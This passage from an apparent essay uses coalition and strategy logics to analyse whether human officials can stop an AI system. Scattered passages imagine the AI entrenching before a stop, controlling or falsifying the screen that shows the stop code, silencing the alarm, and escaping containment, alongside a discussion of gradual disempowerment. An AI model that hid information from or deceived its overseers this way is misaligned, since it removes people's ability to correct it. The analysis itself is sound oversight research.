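The computer scientist Pierre-Yves Schobbens classified versions of ATL by these two features, what agents see and what they remember. He wrote I or i for perfect or imperfect information and R or r for perfect recall or none. With the forgiving keypad, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F stopped comes out as follows:

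| | Official 2 sees which code is right | She doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers past states | true (ATL_IR, the original logic) | true (ATL_iR) |
| She remembers nothing | true (ATL_Ir) | false (ATL_ir) |

Memory makes no difference to what a coalition can achieve when its members see the whole state, as Alur and colleagues found for ATL in general, but it does when they see only part of it. No program can decide every claim about a coalition whose members see only part of the state but remember everything.

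Definitions of memory also differ. Jamroga and Knapik, in *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, treat two histories as the same for an agent if they have equal length and look alike to the agent state by state. Under this definition, an official who sets the code would not remember which code she chose if the system looks the same to her afterwards whichever she picks. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, let agents remember their own actions as well, so she would remember her choice.

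An official who forgets her choice can still stop the system if she follows the plan "set A, then enter A" from the start. But if she pauses halfway to ask what she is able to do, she no longer knows how to stop it. Naumov and Tao describe a traveller in this position, who knows how to reach a fork where some road leads to the goal, but not how to reach one where she will know which road to take. A written procedure can therefore guide forgetful staff through an emergency, provided they don't have to work it out again in the middle.

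The table of Schobbens's variants uses subjective ability, which requires a strategy to work from every state that official 2 considers possible at the start. Objective ability requires only that the strategy work from the actual state. If the system is in run-A, official 2 has objective ability in all four cases, because even entering A forever works. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) adopts the subjective version and compares it to poker or bridge, where a player needs a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents may hold. According to *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013), subjective ability can be expressed as objective ability in a slightly larger game, where the opponent first secretly chooses among the positions the player cannot tell apart.

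An assessor can easily prove the wrong kind of ability. Whoever builds the model knows which state is run-A, so a proof that starts from run-A may use the code without anyone noticing. Objective ability is the right thing to check if the officials will be told the code in time. If they will have to work it out themselves, the proof must also cover run-B.

### One official knows the code, another holds the keypad

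Suppose official 1 knows the code, official 2 still holds the keypad, and the rule that a wrong entry causes a lockout is restored. In run-A, the plan "official 2 enters A" would stop the system. Whether the pair knows this depends on what it means for a group to know something, and Jamroga and Ågotnes argue that no single meaning suits every case. Robbers who can talk beforehand can pool what each has seen, but those who can't must each pick out the same plan separately and know that the others have done so.

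The table compares four readings in two situations. In the first, the officials have no contact. In the second, official 1 has emailed the code and official 2 has read the message, but official 1 cannot know that official 2 has read it.

| Who knows that the plan works | States from which the plan has to work | No contact | Email read, no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1, who instructs official 2 | Those official 1 can't rule out | yes | yes |
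| Both together, if they pool what they know (distributed knowledge) | Those neither of them can rule out | yes | yes |
| Each of them (everybody knows) | Those at least one of them can't rule out | no | yes |
| Each of them, and each knows that the other knows, and so on without end (common knowledge) | Those that a chain of such doubts can reach | no | no |

After the email, both officials know that entering A works. But official 1 can't rule out that official 2 hasn't read the email, in which case official 2 couldn't rule out that the code is B. Entering A would fail if the code were B, so the officials lack common knowledge that it works.

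Different logics build different kinds of group knowledge into the coalition operator. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) requires the strategy to work from every state that any member considers possible, as Schobbens did, while *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) uses common knowledge. Jiang and colleagues use distributed knowledge, which lets each member's strategy depend on everything the coalition knows. In their version of the shell game, one guesser sees where the ball is but can't choose a shell, and the other can choose but hasn't seen the ball. Neither can win alone, but with distributed knowledge they can win together.

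This is reasonable if the guessers can talk. Without a channel, official 2 can't use what official 1 knows, and the "yes" for distributed knowledge describes only what the pair could do if they had a channel. It is safer to model the channel explicitly, as a move in which official 1 sends "A" or "B". The joint strategy in which official 1 sends the code and official 2 enters what arrives is uniform for each of them and works from both running states, though they still have to agree on what the message means. The explicit model also includes the time the message takes. If the AI can entrench, it can do so before the message arrives, so the pair can't be sure of stopping it. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition they still could, because the members share their knowledge instantly.

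The pair doesn't need common knowledge here, because only official 2 has to act. They would need it if both had to enter the code at the same moment and a lone entry caused a lockout. Official 1 would hesitate until sure that official 2 had the code, and official 2 would hesitate until sure that official 1 was sure. Naumov and Tao cite the Two Generals' Problem, the standard example of how unreliable messages can keep people from reaching the common knowledge that a joint action may require.

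Members with equal power may still differ in what they know how to do. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, vote left or right and the majority decides, so any two can determine the result. In one state, any pair can reach the goal by voting right. But *a* and *b* can't rule out being in a state where they would have to vote left, so they don't know how to reach the goal. *b* and *c* are also unsure which state they are in, but voting right works in every state they can't rule out, so they do know how. Similarly, if a charter lets any two of three officials stop a system, a pair can reliably use that power only if it has the information it needs.

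### When a new member weakens a coalition

When every member has to know that the plan works, adding a member can make a coalition less able, which can't happen in plain ATL.

Suppose official 1 knows the code and holds the keypad, so she can stop the system alone. Adding official 3, who does not know the code, does not by itself change what they can do. Official 1 can follow the rule "enter the right code", which works in every running state, so official 3 knows the rule will work even without knowing which code she will enter.

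But suppose official 3 has been travelling and can't rule out that a lockout has already happened. No plan works from lockout, so official 3 doesn't know that any plan works. On the everybody-knows reading, "officials 1 and 3 can stop the system" is then false, although "official 1 can stop the system" is true. The coalition fails only because the operator requires official 3, who has no part in the plan and can't obstruct it, to be sure of success as well.

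Jiang and colleagues illustrate the same kind of loss with a guesser who sees the ball and picks the shell, joined by another who sees nothing and does nothing. Their example doesn't work under Schobbens's definition. "Pick the shell with the ball" is uniform for the guesser who follows it, and it wins wherever the ball is, so the newcomer's ignorance doesn't cause a loss. The loss occurs only if the plan fails in some state the newcomer can't rule out.

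On the everybody-knows reading, "humanity can stop this system" is almost certainly false, because somebody somewhere can't rule out that it is already too late, even if a competent team could stop it within the hour. Distributed knowledge restores the rule that larger groups can do more, but it counts humanity as able to stop the system even if the plan requires facts scattered among people who will never meet. It is more useful to name two groups, those who would carry out the plan and those who can identify it. Adding people to the first group then doesn't make the claim false.

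### Acting blind

In *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, Farestam and Gurov (2025) study a game in which a human presses the buttons of an alarm clock that doesn't show whether the alarm is on. The reset button turns the alarm off, and the other button toggles it. An AI sees whether the alarm is on, but it can't press the buttons or see which one the human presses. In the morning, the alarm may be on or off.

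After one reset, both know that the alarm is off, but this never becomes common knowledge, however often the human presses reset. Suppose the alarm was off all along. The AI sees it stay off, infers that the human pressed reset, and so knows that the human knows. But the human doesn't know whether the alarm was on before. If it had been on, the AI would have seen it turn off and couldn't have told a reset from a toggle. The human therefore can't be sure that the AI knows that the human knows. Each further press adds two levels of "everybody knows that", so *n* presses give 2*n* levels but never 2*n* + 1.

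The first press is enough for someone who only wants the alarm off. The missing levels could matter when an operator and an AI monitor have to take the next step together, for example if the monitor should release a backup only when it is sure the operator knows the system has stopped. A display that both can see would solve the problem.

### Comparing runs

No single run can show that a strategy is uniform. If a log shows official 2 entering A and stopping the system, she may have known the code or guessed it. To find out whether her rule depends on information she isn't supposed to have, an auditor has to compare this run with one where the code was B but everything looked the same to her. Computer scientists call a property defined by comparing several runs a hyperproperty. Many security requirements have this form, such as the requirement that changing a secret never changes what an outsider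 sees.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, show how to translate claims in either direction between two extensions of strategy logic. The first labels each strategy variable with an observation, so ∃xᵒ means "there is a strategy x that depends only on what observation o reveals". The second, HyperSL, has no such labels but allows a formula to compare several runs.

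The translation removes the labels by adding a condition for each strategy: on any two runs, whatever the other agents do, an agent following the strategy makes the same moves for as long as the runs look the same under o. The reverse translation places several copies of the system side by side and lets each strategy observe only its own copy. The result doesn't cover formulas with a claim about strategies inside a temporal operator, such as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X stopped, the formula for always remaining able to stop the system.

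A safety board could use the same comparison by running a drill twice with different codes, keeping everything that official 2 can see according to the model the same. If she enters the right code both times, either she was lucky or she has a source of information that the model leaves out, perhaps a note on the wall.

### When the AI controls what the officials see

Suppose the stop code appears on a screen that the AI controls. If the AI can show A when the right code is B, then seeing A doesn't rule out run-B, and the screen doesn't help official 2 guarantee a stop. If the modeller treats the screen as equipment that always shows the right code, "enter what the screen shows" is a uniform strategy that guarantees a stop. Whether the officials know how to stop the AI therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about the AI.

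Huang and van der Meyden's logic can express this assumption explicitly, because it can describe what an agent would know if she also knew another agent's strategy. For example, Official 2 would know the code if she knew that the AI's rule was to show it truthfully. A safety case that relies on the screen therefore needs evidence that the AI follows this rule. A safety case based on the committee's original buttons doesn't need that evidence, because "press" works whatever a screen shows.

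An AI can also reduce the officials' control merely by hiding information. With buttons and an alarm, the officials could follow the rule "wait while the system runs, press when the alarm sounds". If the AI can silence the alarm, the officials can't tell the alarm state from the run state, so this rule is no longer uniform. They can still prevent lockout by pressing straight away, but then they also shut down a compliant AI, so they have lost the ability to stop the system only when necessary.

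In the extreme case, the officials can never rule out any state the AI might be in. Security engineers call this condition nondeducibility, and Huang and van der Meyden give a formula for it. Engineers want it to hold so that an attacker can't deduce a secret, but it would be disastrous for overseeing an AI, because the officials would have to treat a compliant system and a hostile one alike.

These logics can't represent false beliefs, so they model a deceived official as one who can't tell two states apart. An official who is merely uncertain might sensibly wait or ask a colleague, but one who trusts a false screen will enter the wrong code and cause the lockout herself. The formula correctly implies that she has no guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely she is to do harm.

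An AI adviser may also be the only party that can identify the right strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that can't tell what state its market is in and hires two consultants. One can recognise an oligopoly and the other a bad market. When conditions favour small firms, neither consultant can identify the right move alone, but together they can, by elimination. In a bad market, even together they can't give the company a single strategy to follow to the end, because the company remembers nothing and can't tell when the market has changed. They can only advise it to wait and ask them again. If an AI replaces the consultants and the strategy is meant to stop that AI, the officials need its honest help, perhaps more than once.

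Jamroga and Ågotnes's logic could also express what such an adviser ought to do. One formula means that agent *a* knows how to keep agent *b* always knowing how to win. A weaker one means only that *a* knows how to keep *b* aware that a winning strategy exists. An AI that kept reminding official 2 that there is a stop code would satisfy the weaker requirement. To satisfy the stronger one, it would have to ensure that she always knew whether the code was A or B.

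## Agreeing on a plan and carrying it out

Two officials can know everything relevant about an AI system and still fail to stop it, because neither knows what the other will do. Suppose the system has two stop procedures, left and right. Officials 1 and 2 cannot communicate, and both must act at the same moment, each starting one procedure. The system stops if they choose the same procedure; otherwise, a lockout occurs.

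| | Official 2 starts left | Official 2 starts right |
|---|---|---|
| Official 1 starts left | stopped | lockout |
| Official 1 starts right | lockout | stopped |

In this two-procedure game, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X stopped is true because "both start left" guarantees the result. The officials may even have common knowledge that this plan works, which meets the strictest test of group knowledge from the keypad example. But they also have common knowledge that "both start right" works. If each flips a coin to choose between the two, they choose differently half the time and lock themselves out.

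Officials who lean the same way are more likely to match. If each starts left with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 82% for p = 0.9. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, offering a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads, so about three quarters of randomly chosen pairs would have matched. If officials matched at that rate, the stop switch would cause a lockout about one time in four, which is too often to be acceptable.

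### Discarding strategies until the rest fit together

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, object that coalition logics ignore the problem of agreeing on a plan. They argue that the existence of a working plan is enough only if the members can communicate freely and so settle on one. They propose a stronger condition, joint ability, which requires the members to know enough to choose compatible parts in a plan.

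The test for joint ability uses a procedure that game theorists call iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. Each member starts with all her strategies and discards any for which she has a better one. A strategy is better than another if, given what her colleagues might still do, it succeeds whenever the other would and also in some case where the other would fail. All members do this at the same time, then repeat the comparison, considering only the strategies they believe their colleagues have kept. The team is jointly able if every combination of the strategies that survive all rounds achieves the goal, whereas ATL requires only that one combination of strategies does.

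The original stop committee passes this test. If an official presses, the stop succeeds as long as at least one colleague also presses, whereas if the official waits, both colleagues must press. All three officials therefore discard "wait" in the first round, leaving only the combination in which they all press, and the stop succeeds.

In the two-procedure game, starting left succeeds only if the colleague also starts left, and starting right only if the colleague also starts right. Neither choice is better than the other, so neither official discards anything. All four combinations remain, and two of them cause a lockout, so the pair isn't jointly able to stop the system. If the officials could also wait, they would discard waiting at once because it never stops the system, but the same four combinations would remain.

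Only coalition members discard plans in this test, so the surviving plans have to work whatever the AI does, as in ATL. Joint ability also does not assume that the members will choose compatible plans, which ATL does.

### Conventions, messages and separate jobs

A convention can remove strategies before the test begins, and it can coordinate both officials even if it binds only one. Suppose a standing order obliges official 2 to start left, and official 1 knows that official 2 will obey. Official 1 can then never succeed by starting right, so she discards that strategy, and the only remaining combination is that both start left.

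The wording of the goal can have the same effect. Suppose the charter requires the officials to stop the system by the left procedure. Each then discards "right" in the first round, and the pair is jointly able. If the charter requires only that they stop the system, they are not jointly able, even though this goal is easier. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that a team may be able to achieve a demanding goal but not a weaker one that follows from it. This can't happen in ATL, because any strategy that ensures the demanding goal also ensures the weaker one. A charter that leaves the method open out of respect for the officials' judgment may therefore make them less able to act.

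A message does not help the officials if nothing fixes what its words mean or obliges the sender to act on them. Suppose official 1 can send the word "left" or "right" before both choose. She then has four strategies, one for each pair of word and action. Official 2 also has four, one for each way of responding to the two words. Of the 16 combinations, 8 stop the system. None of the strategies is better than another, so neither official discards any.

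If official 2 can instead see which procedure official 1 has started, the strategy "copy her" succeeds whatever official 1 does, so official 2 discards all other strategies. Official 1 keeps both "left" and "right", and both succeed when official 2 copies. A message has the same effect if both officials know that it always matches what official 1 does. In either case, official 2 must get the information before the AI can entrench.

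Agents with separate jobs can carry out a plan without signalling to each other. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2009), in *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, describe a safe with two locks. Two agents take turns and must open the safe in exactly four steps, without setting off an alarm, by pressing the right button on lock A and then on lock B. If one agent can inspect and operate only lock A and the other only lock B, they are jointly able to open the safe, even if neither sees what the other does. Each agent looks up the combination for her own lock and then presses the right button.

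If both agents can operate both locks and neither sees the other's actions, they may lose their joint ability to open the safe. Even if one agent knows both combinations and has a plan to open the safe alone, the plan fails if the other also starts pressing buttons. So giving every official every power as a backup can make a team less reliable, unless it also has a rule about who acts first.

### Members who are wrong about each other

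Officials can also be mistaken when they agree on a plan by reasoning privately. *Epistemic JAADL* (Liu, Liang and Liu, 2023) sets out a logic, EJAADL, that applies the discarding test to games with simultaneous moves and lets agents hold false beliefs. An agent discards a strategy if she believes another is better, whether or not it is.

Suppose official 1's manual wrongly lists the "right" procedure as broken, and official 2's manual wrongly lists the "left" one. Each official assumes that the other has the same manual, and each believes that the pair is jointly able. Official 1 therefore chooses "left" and official 2 chooses "right", which causes a lockout. They are certain to fail, whereas coin flips would have worked half the time. Liu and colleagues construct a similar case, where both agents believe in a joint ability that they lack.

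A joint drill would therefore expose the mismatch immediately, but asking the officials whether they could stop the system would not, and drilling each official separately might not either.

The logic can express the difference between these errors and a missing plan. In the example with the manuals, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X stopped is true but the formula for joint ability is false, so the committee needs a second copy of the same manual. If both formulas were false, it would need new equipment or new powers.

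### Requiring a shared strategy

One can require coalition members to follow the same plan instead of asking whether they will converge on one. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) adds this requirement to ATL*. In the resulting logic, HyperATL*_S, the coalition operator can include a list of agent pairs, and both agents in a pair must use the same strategy.

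In the two-procedure game, if officials 1 and 2 must share a strategy, they always start the same procedure, so the system stops. But the logic doesn't represent how they come to share a strategy. If two manuals are in circulation, and either would work if both officials had it, the formula is true, but the officials may still fail by following different ones.

Members who all follow the same strategy can't specialise, which may slow them down. HyperATL*_S can express whether it does, because its formulas can compare several runs of a system. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a formula stating that robots can all follow one strategy and still reach a target as soon as they could with separate ones. A safety board could ask the same about a single emergency manual for all its staff. It could also ask whether the full committee can stop the system sooner than two members can. A program can always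 decide whether a formula is true, but each further layer of strategies may increase the computation needed doubly exponentially.

The sharing requirement can also apply to agents outside the coalition, such as two copies of one AI model. Suppose a lockout occurs only if the copies act differently in the same round. If they must share a strategy and see the same states, a lockout is impossible. This assumption is risky for real AI systems, because two copies may act differently if they receive different inputs or if their outputs are partly random. A modeller who isn't sure the assumption holds should let the copies choose separately.

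### When pressing has a cost

Joint ability means that the members know enough to reach a goal "should they choose to do so", in Ghaderi and colleagues' words. It doesn't imply that they would choose to, even on the stop committee, where they have no trouble coordinating.

Suppose that each official who presses suffers a loss c, perhaps a missed promotion or angry phone calls, and that stopping the system gives every official a benefit b, where b > c > 0. Suppose also that the AI entrenches whenever it can, so the officials get one chance. An official's best choice depends on how many colleagues press.

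| Colleagues who press | Her payoff if she presses | Her payoff if she waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −c | 0 | wait |
| One | b − c | 0 | press |
| Two | b − c | b | wait |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Nobody pressing is an equilibrium, since a lone presser would lose c and achieve nothing. Exactly two pressing is also an equilibrium, because either of the two would lose b and save only c by waiting, and the third official has no reason to press. One or three pressing is not an equilibrium, because any official who pressed would have done better by waiting.

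The officials all prefer any equilibrium with two presses to the one with none. But there are three such equilibria, one for each pair, and each official would rather be the one who doesn't press. If all three press with the same probability p, and c is more than half of b, the only equilibrium is that nobody presses. Pressing is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly one colleague presses is at least c/b, and that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

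### In some equilibrium, or in all of them

Rational verification replaces ATL's "whatever the others do" with "whatever the agents do while pursuing their own goals". *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. If every other driver might conspire to kill the passenger, the safest strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage, so this worst-case assumption does not give a useful specification. According to *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023), systems that include human users also need this approach, because designers usually expect such systems to work only when people pursue their own objectives.

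*Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) lists three questions that a program called EVE can answer: whether a game has an equilibrium, whether a formula holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in all of them. For the stop committee with costs and the formula F stopped, the answers are yes, yes and no. Stopping the system is therefore compatible with everyone's interests, but so is leaving it running. Assurance that the system will be stopped requires the formula to hold in every equilibrium.

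*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) explains that EVE describes each agent's goal by a temporal formula, so an agent either achieves the goal or doesn't. Users therefore can't directly enter a cost such as c. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) also studies agents who want a high average payoff over time, which can include costs.

Strategy logic can state that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the officials' strategies, z the AI's strategy of always entrenching, and γ₁ something official 1 wants. The condition for official 1 is

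[∃y (1, y)(2, x₂)(3, x₃)(AI, z) γ₁] → (1, x₁)(2, x₂)(3, x₃)(AI, z) γ₁.

This means that if she could achieve γ₁ by changing only her own strategy, she already achieves it. The stop committee has four possible payoffs, so each official needs three such conditions, with γ₁ meaning a payoff of at least b in the first, at least b − c in the second and at least 0 in the third. Putting "there are strategies" in front of all nine conditions gives the claim about some equilibrium, and "for all strategies that meet these conditions" gives the claim about all equilibria.

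The answer can depend on the kind of equilibrium. Suppose the officials decide in order, each seeing the earlier choices, and the switch counts the presses only at the end, before the AI can react. "Nobody ever presses" is still a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on official 3 refusing to press even after official 2 has pressed, when pressing would gain her b − c. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring everyone to make their best choice in every situation, including those the plan avoids. In the only one here, officials 2 and 3 press, and official 1 gets the benefit without pressing. So the system stops in all subgame-perfect equilibria but not in all Nash equilibria.

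A claim about all equilibria can also be true because there are none. In the channel-guessing game, suppose the human wants containment and the AI wants to escape. Without randomness, the loser would always do better by switching channels, so no equilibrium exists. "The AI stays contained in every equilibrium" and "the AI escapes in every equilibrium" are then both true. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* calls a similar problem the "temptation of chaos" and fixes it by considering behaviour that is as close to rational as the game allows. Here, that includes all four combinations of channels, so the claim of containment is false, as it should be.

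### Members with goals of their own

In *The Temporal Logic of Coalitional Goal Assignments in Concurrent Multiplayer Games*, Enqvist and Goranko (2022) doubt that equilibria are the right standard when agents have goals that they either achieve or don't. An agent who will fail anyway can't do worse by deviating, so she has no reason to follow the plan. In their logic, coalition members cooperate on condition that the common plan protects their own goals.

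The operator assigns goals to some or all groups. The formula is true if a single plan for everyone lets each of these groups ensure its own goal by following its part, even if everyone outside the group deviates. For example, suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange passwords to their data. Their common goal is that each gets access to the other's data. Alice's own goal is that Bob never has access to her data unless she has access to his, and Bob's is the reverse. A plan in which Alice sends her password first achieves the common goal if Bob cooperates, but it doesn't ensure Alice's own goal if he deviates.

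On the stop committee, each official might agree to help on condition that she never presses in vain. Write vain₁ for "official 1 has pressed without the system stopping", and likewise for the others. The claim is then

⟨[{1,2,3} ▸ F stopped; {1} ▸ G not vain₁; {2} ▸ G not vain₂; {3} ▸ G not vain₃]⟩.

It is false because any plan that stops the system has some official pressing in a round when her colleagues might not do their part. The ATL formula is true because it treats the three officials as a single coalition whose members always do their part.

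The new formula is true of a different switch, which keeps each press secret and discards it unless a second official presses in the same round. Nobody can then press in vain, and if all three press, the system stops. Enqvist and Goranko would call the plan for all three to press a co-equilibrium, which is a plan that achieves the common goal if everyone follows it and protects anyone who follows it if the others don't. If the new switch also ensures that an official loses nothing by pressing alone, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to press, but only a weak one.

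The order of moves can matter here too. In another example from Enqvist and Goranko, three sheep and three wolves must cross a river, and the wolves eat the sheep wherever wolves outnumber sheep. If all the animals choose at once, no plan gets everyone across and protects the sheep from wolves that break the agreement. A safe plan exists if the wolves must choose first, because the sheep can then respond to any betrayal. An institution that relies on an AI system's cooperation would likewise be safer committing its own resources only after seeing what the system has done.

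### Whether unwillingness is a kind of inability

A defender of the ATL formula can reply that officials who could press but don't are unwilling rather than unable, and that the formula concerns only ability. David Estlund defends this distinction in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He argues that a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside can't excuse himself by pleading that he is too selfish to do otherwise. On his account, someone is able to do a thing if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. The stop committee meets this standard, because if all its members tried to stop the system, they would succeed.

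The reply is right about what "able" means, but a group differs from the man with the rubbish. He is held back by his own unwillingness, but official 1 can't overcome the unwillingness of officials 2 and 3 by trying harder. To her it is a fact about the world, like a jammed button. "We could stop it but we won't" can be true of the committee while every member truthfully says "I can't". Both claims about ability hold in ATL, since ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩F stopped is true and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F stopped is false.

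In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund discusses a case with this structure. A patient will die unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would only make the death more painful, and each doctor intends to go golfing whatever the other does. The surgeon shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch, and the other doctor has no wound to stitch. It is hard to name a duty that either has broken, yet the patient dies when the two could have saved him.

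Some motives may also be too strong to count as mere unwillingness. David Wiens argues in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* (2016) that, even on Estlund's own analysis of ability, motivational limits can restrict what justice demands. An official whose child depends on a hospital the AI system runs might be unable to bring herself to press. A cautious modeller would treat her as absent when calculating the quorum.

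*Political Feasibility* (Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, 2012) helps keep the two matters apart by distinguishing hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, from soft ones, such as economic and cultural conditions, which make an outcome less likely and can change over time. In a game structure, the available moves are suited to representing hard constraints, and costs such as c are suited to representing soft ones. Deleting the "press" move because officials are reluctant would hide that a smaller c might be enough to make them act.

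An institution can often change the cost. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that members of large groups often won't pursue a shared interest without a separate reward or penalty for each of them. Suppose an official who waits when the system needs stopping faces a fine larger than c. Pressing is then better for her whatever her colleagues do, and the system stops in every equilibrium. The fine works only if someone else is willing to impose it, and that person may face a cost too. Someone must also judge afterwards whether the system needed stopping, or the officials will press at every scare.

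So the distinction between unwillingness and inability matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix, but it does little to reassure people who depend on the switch. They need evidence that the committee can stop the system and that its members would have reason to do so.

### An ability that people may never use

The most developed account of humanity losing control without a decisive contest is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has reason to listen to them. If AI systems replace people as workers, creators and administrators, this reason weakens, even if no AI system plots against anyone. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might come to resemble one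 funded by oil, with little need for its citizens' consent.

At the start of such a process, "humanity can limit its dependence on AI" would be true, because people would still hold the offices, cast the votes and be able to switch the systems off. But a firm that refuses cheap AI labour may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Each would benefit from restraint only if enough others joined in. The stop committee has the same problem, but with far fewer members and a much lower quorum.

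The loss c from pressing a button can also grow as people come to depend on the systems. Suppose c rises a little each year on the stop committee while b stays the same. As long as c is below b, the system stops in some equilibrium. Once c exceeds b, pressing is never worthwhile for any official, so the only equilibrium is that nobody presses. The ATL formula stays true as long as the buttons work, so an overseer would need to check the equilibria as well to notice that the officials no longer had any reason to press.

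The comparison with the committee is weakest for voting. Voting takes little effort, and a voter doesn't suffer for being in the minority, so citizens could limit AI through elections even if no firm would do so alone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the spheres affect one another. Economic power can influence legislation, and AI-made culture can change what voters want. Their argument can't establish how strong these effects will be, which is an empirical question, but it does show that humanity could keep its formal powers for years while its practical control declined.

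AI companies could face a version of this problem. Suppose the heads of several rival companies would all prefer to develop AI more slowly if the others did too. Any company could slow its own work, but if it did so alone, it might only fall behind. A joint public call for a slowdown would not remove that disadvantage, but an enforced law that applied to all of them would.

### Who answers for the failure

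If the officials could have stopped the system and didn't, someone will want to know who is accountable. Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, use ATL to define accountability. A team is accountable for a failure if it had the task of bringing about a result by a certain point, it had a strategy for doing so at some time after receiving the task, and the result didn't come about. No smaller team within it can meet the same conditions, so people whose help wasn't needed aren't held accountable.

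Suppose the charter gives the task of stopping the system to the whole stop committee, and nobody presses. The committee is accountable, but no individual official is, because none of them had the task alone or could have carried it out alone. This is an accountability void, similar to the case of the polluted river, for which neither factory was responsible.

To fill the void, Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide accountability equally among the accountable teams, and then equally among the members of each. In their example, a project needs six units of vaccine, and agents 1, 2 and 3 can deliver five, three and two units respectively. The organiser gives the task to agents 1 and 2 and, as a backup, to agents 1 and 3. If no vaccine arrives, each team bears half of the accountability. Agent 1 belongs to both teams, so it bears half of the total, and agents 2 and 3 bear a quarter each. On the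 stop committee, each official bears a third, whether the charter gives the task to the whole committee or to each of the three pairs.

These shares depend on who had the task and who was able to perform it, not on what anyone did. If official 1 pressed and her colleagues waited, she still bears a third. Yazdanpanah and colleagues separate accountability from blame, so she may owe only an explanation, and she can explain that she pressed. But the shares would be a poor basis for fines. Suppose the officials split a fine equally whenever they fail to stop the system. If both her colleagues wait, an official pays her share whether or not she presses, and pressing costs her an additional c. So however large the fine, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to press. Fining only the officials who waited would remove this equilibrium if each one's fine exceeded c.

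The definition also assumes that a team with a strategy can coordinate on it. In the two-procedure game, officials 1 and 2 would each be half accountable for a lockout they could not reliably avoid. If the definition required joint ability instead of the ATL condition, neither would be accountable. The failure would then be the fault of whoever was responsible for giving them a common procedure, if anyone was.

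Gradual disempowerment leaves an even larger gap. Humanity might have had a strategy for keeping control throughout, but the definition also requires that someone had given it that task. Unless particular governments or institutions accept the task while they can still perform it, no team would be accountable, so there would be no accountability to divide among members.

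## Strategies that real people can follow, and odds instead of certainty

Officials who agree on a plan and want to carry it out can still fail if the plan is too complicated to follow. A strategy in ATL can be any table that assigns a move to every state, or even to every history of states. Suppose an official watches a panel of 20 lights, each on or off. The panel has 2²⁰ settings, a little over a million, and the only table that stops the AI system might assign "press" to half of them without any pattern. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F stopped is true if such a table exists. A computer could look up the right row in time, but no official could learn the table.

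### Short lists of rules

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2017), in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, consider only strategies simple enough for a person to understand, memorise and execute, which they call natural strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so some rule always applies.

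The size of a list is the number of symbols in its conditions, counting each basic fact and each "and", "or" and "not" as one symbol. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that coalition A can ensure φ with lists whose sizes add up to at most k.

Jamroga and colleagues give the example of a ticket machine. If the customer has no ticket and has selected nothing, she selects one. If she has no ticket and has selected one, she pays. Otherwise she does nothing. The three conditions have five, four and one symbols, so the strategy has size 10. Shortening the second condition to "no ticket" gives an equivalent list of size 8, because the first rule already covers the case where she has selected nothing.

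For the stop committee with an alarm, each official needs only this list:

| Condition | Action | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is sounding | press | 1 |
| Always true | wait | 1 |

If officials 1 and 2 both follow it, they prevent a lockout whatever official 3 and the AI do. Their lists have a total size of 4, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩^≤4 G not lockout is true. With a bound of 3 it is false, because one official's list could only be "always wait". It couldn't be "always press", since nobody can press once the system has stopped. The list would be just as short on a panel with 20 lights if one of them was the alarm.

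Adding official 3 to the coalition makes the formula with bound 4 false, because even a member with nothing to do needs a list of size 1, which brings the total to 5. In plain ATL, a larger group can do whatever a smaller group inside it can do, and the bound breaks this rule only because it applies to the total. A board of fifteen whose members all follow the same two lines would have a total size of 30, though each member has to remember only two lines. For human committees, it would be better to limit the size of each member's list.

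### How much a voting system asks of voters

Voting systems provide the most detailed test of this measure. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020) studies vVote, an electronic system that the Australian state of Victoria used in its 2014 election. A voter marks a ballot that lists the candidates in random order, destroys the list and keeps a receipt. After the election, she can compare her receipt with a public website to check that the system recorded her vote correctly. This protects the election only if enough voters bother to check.

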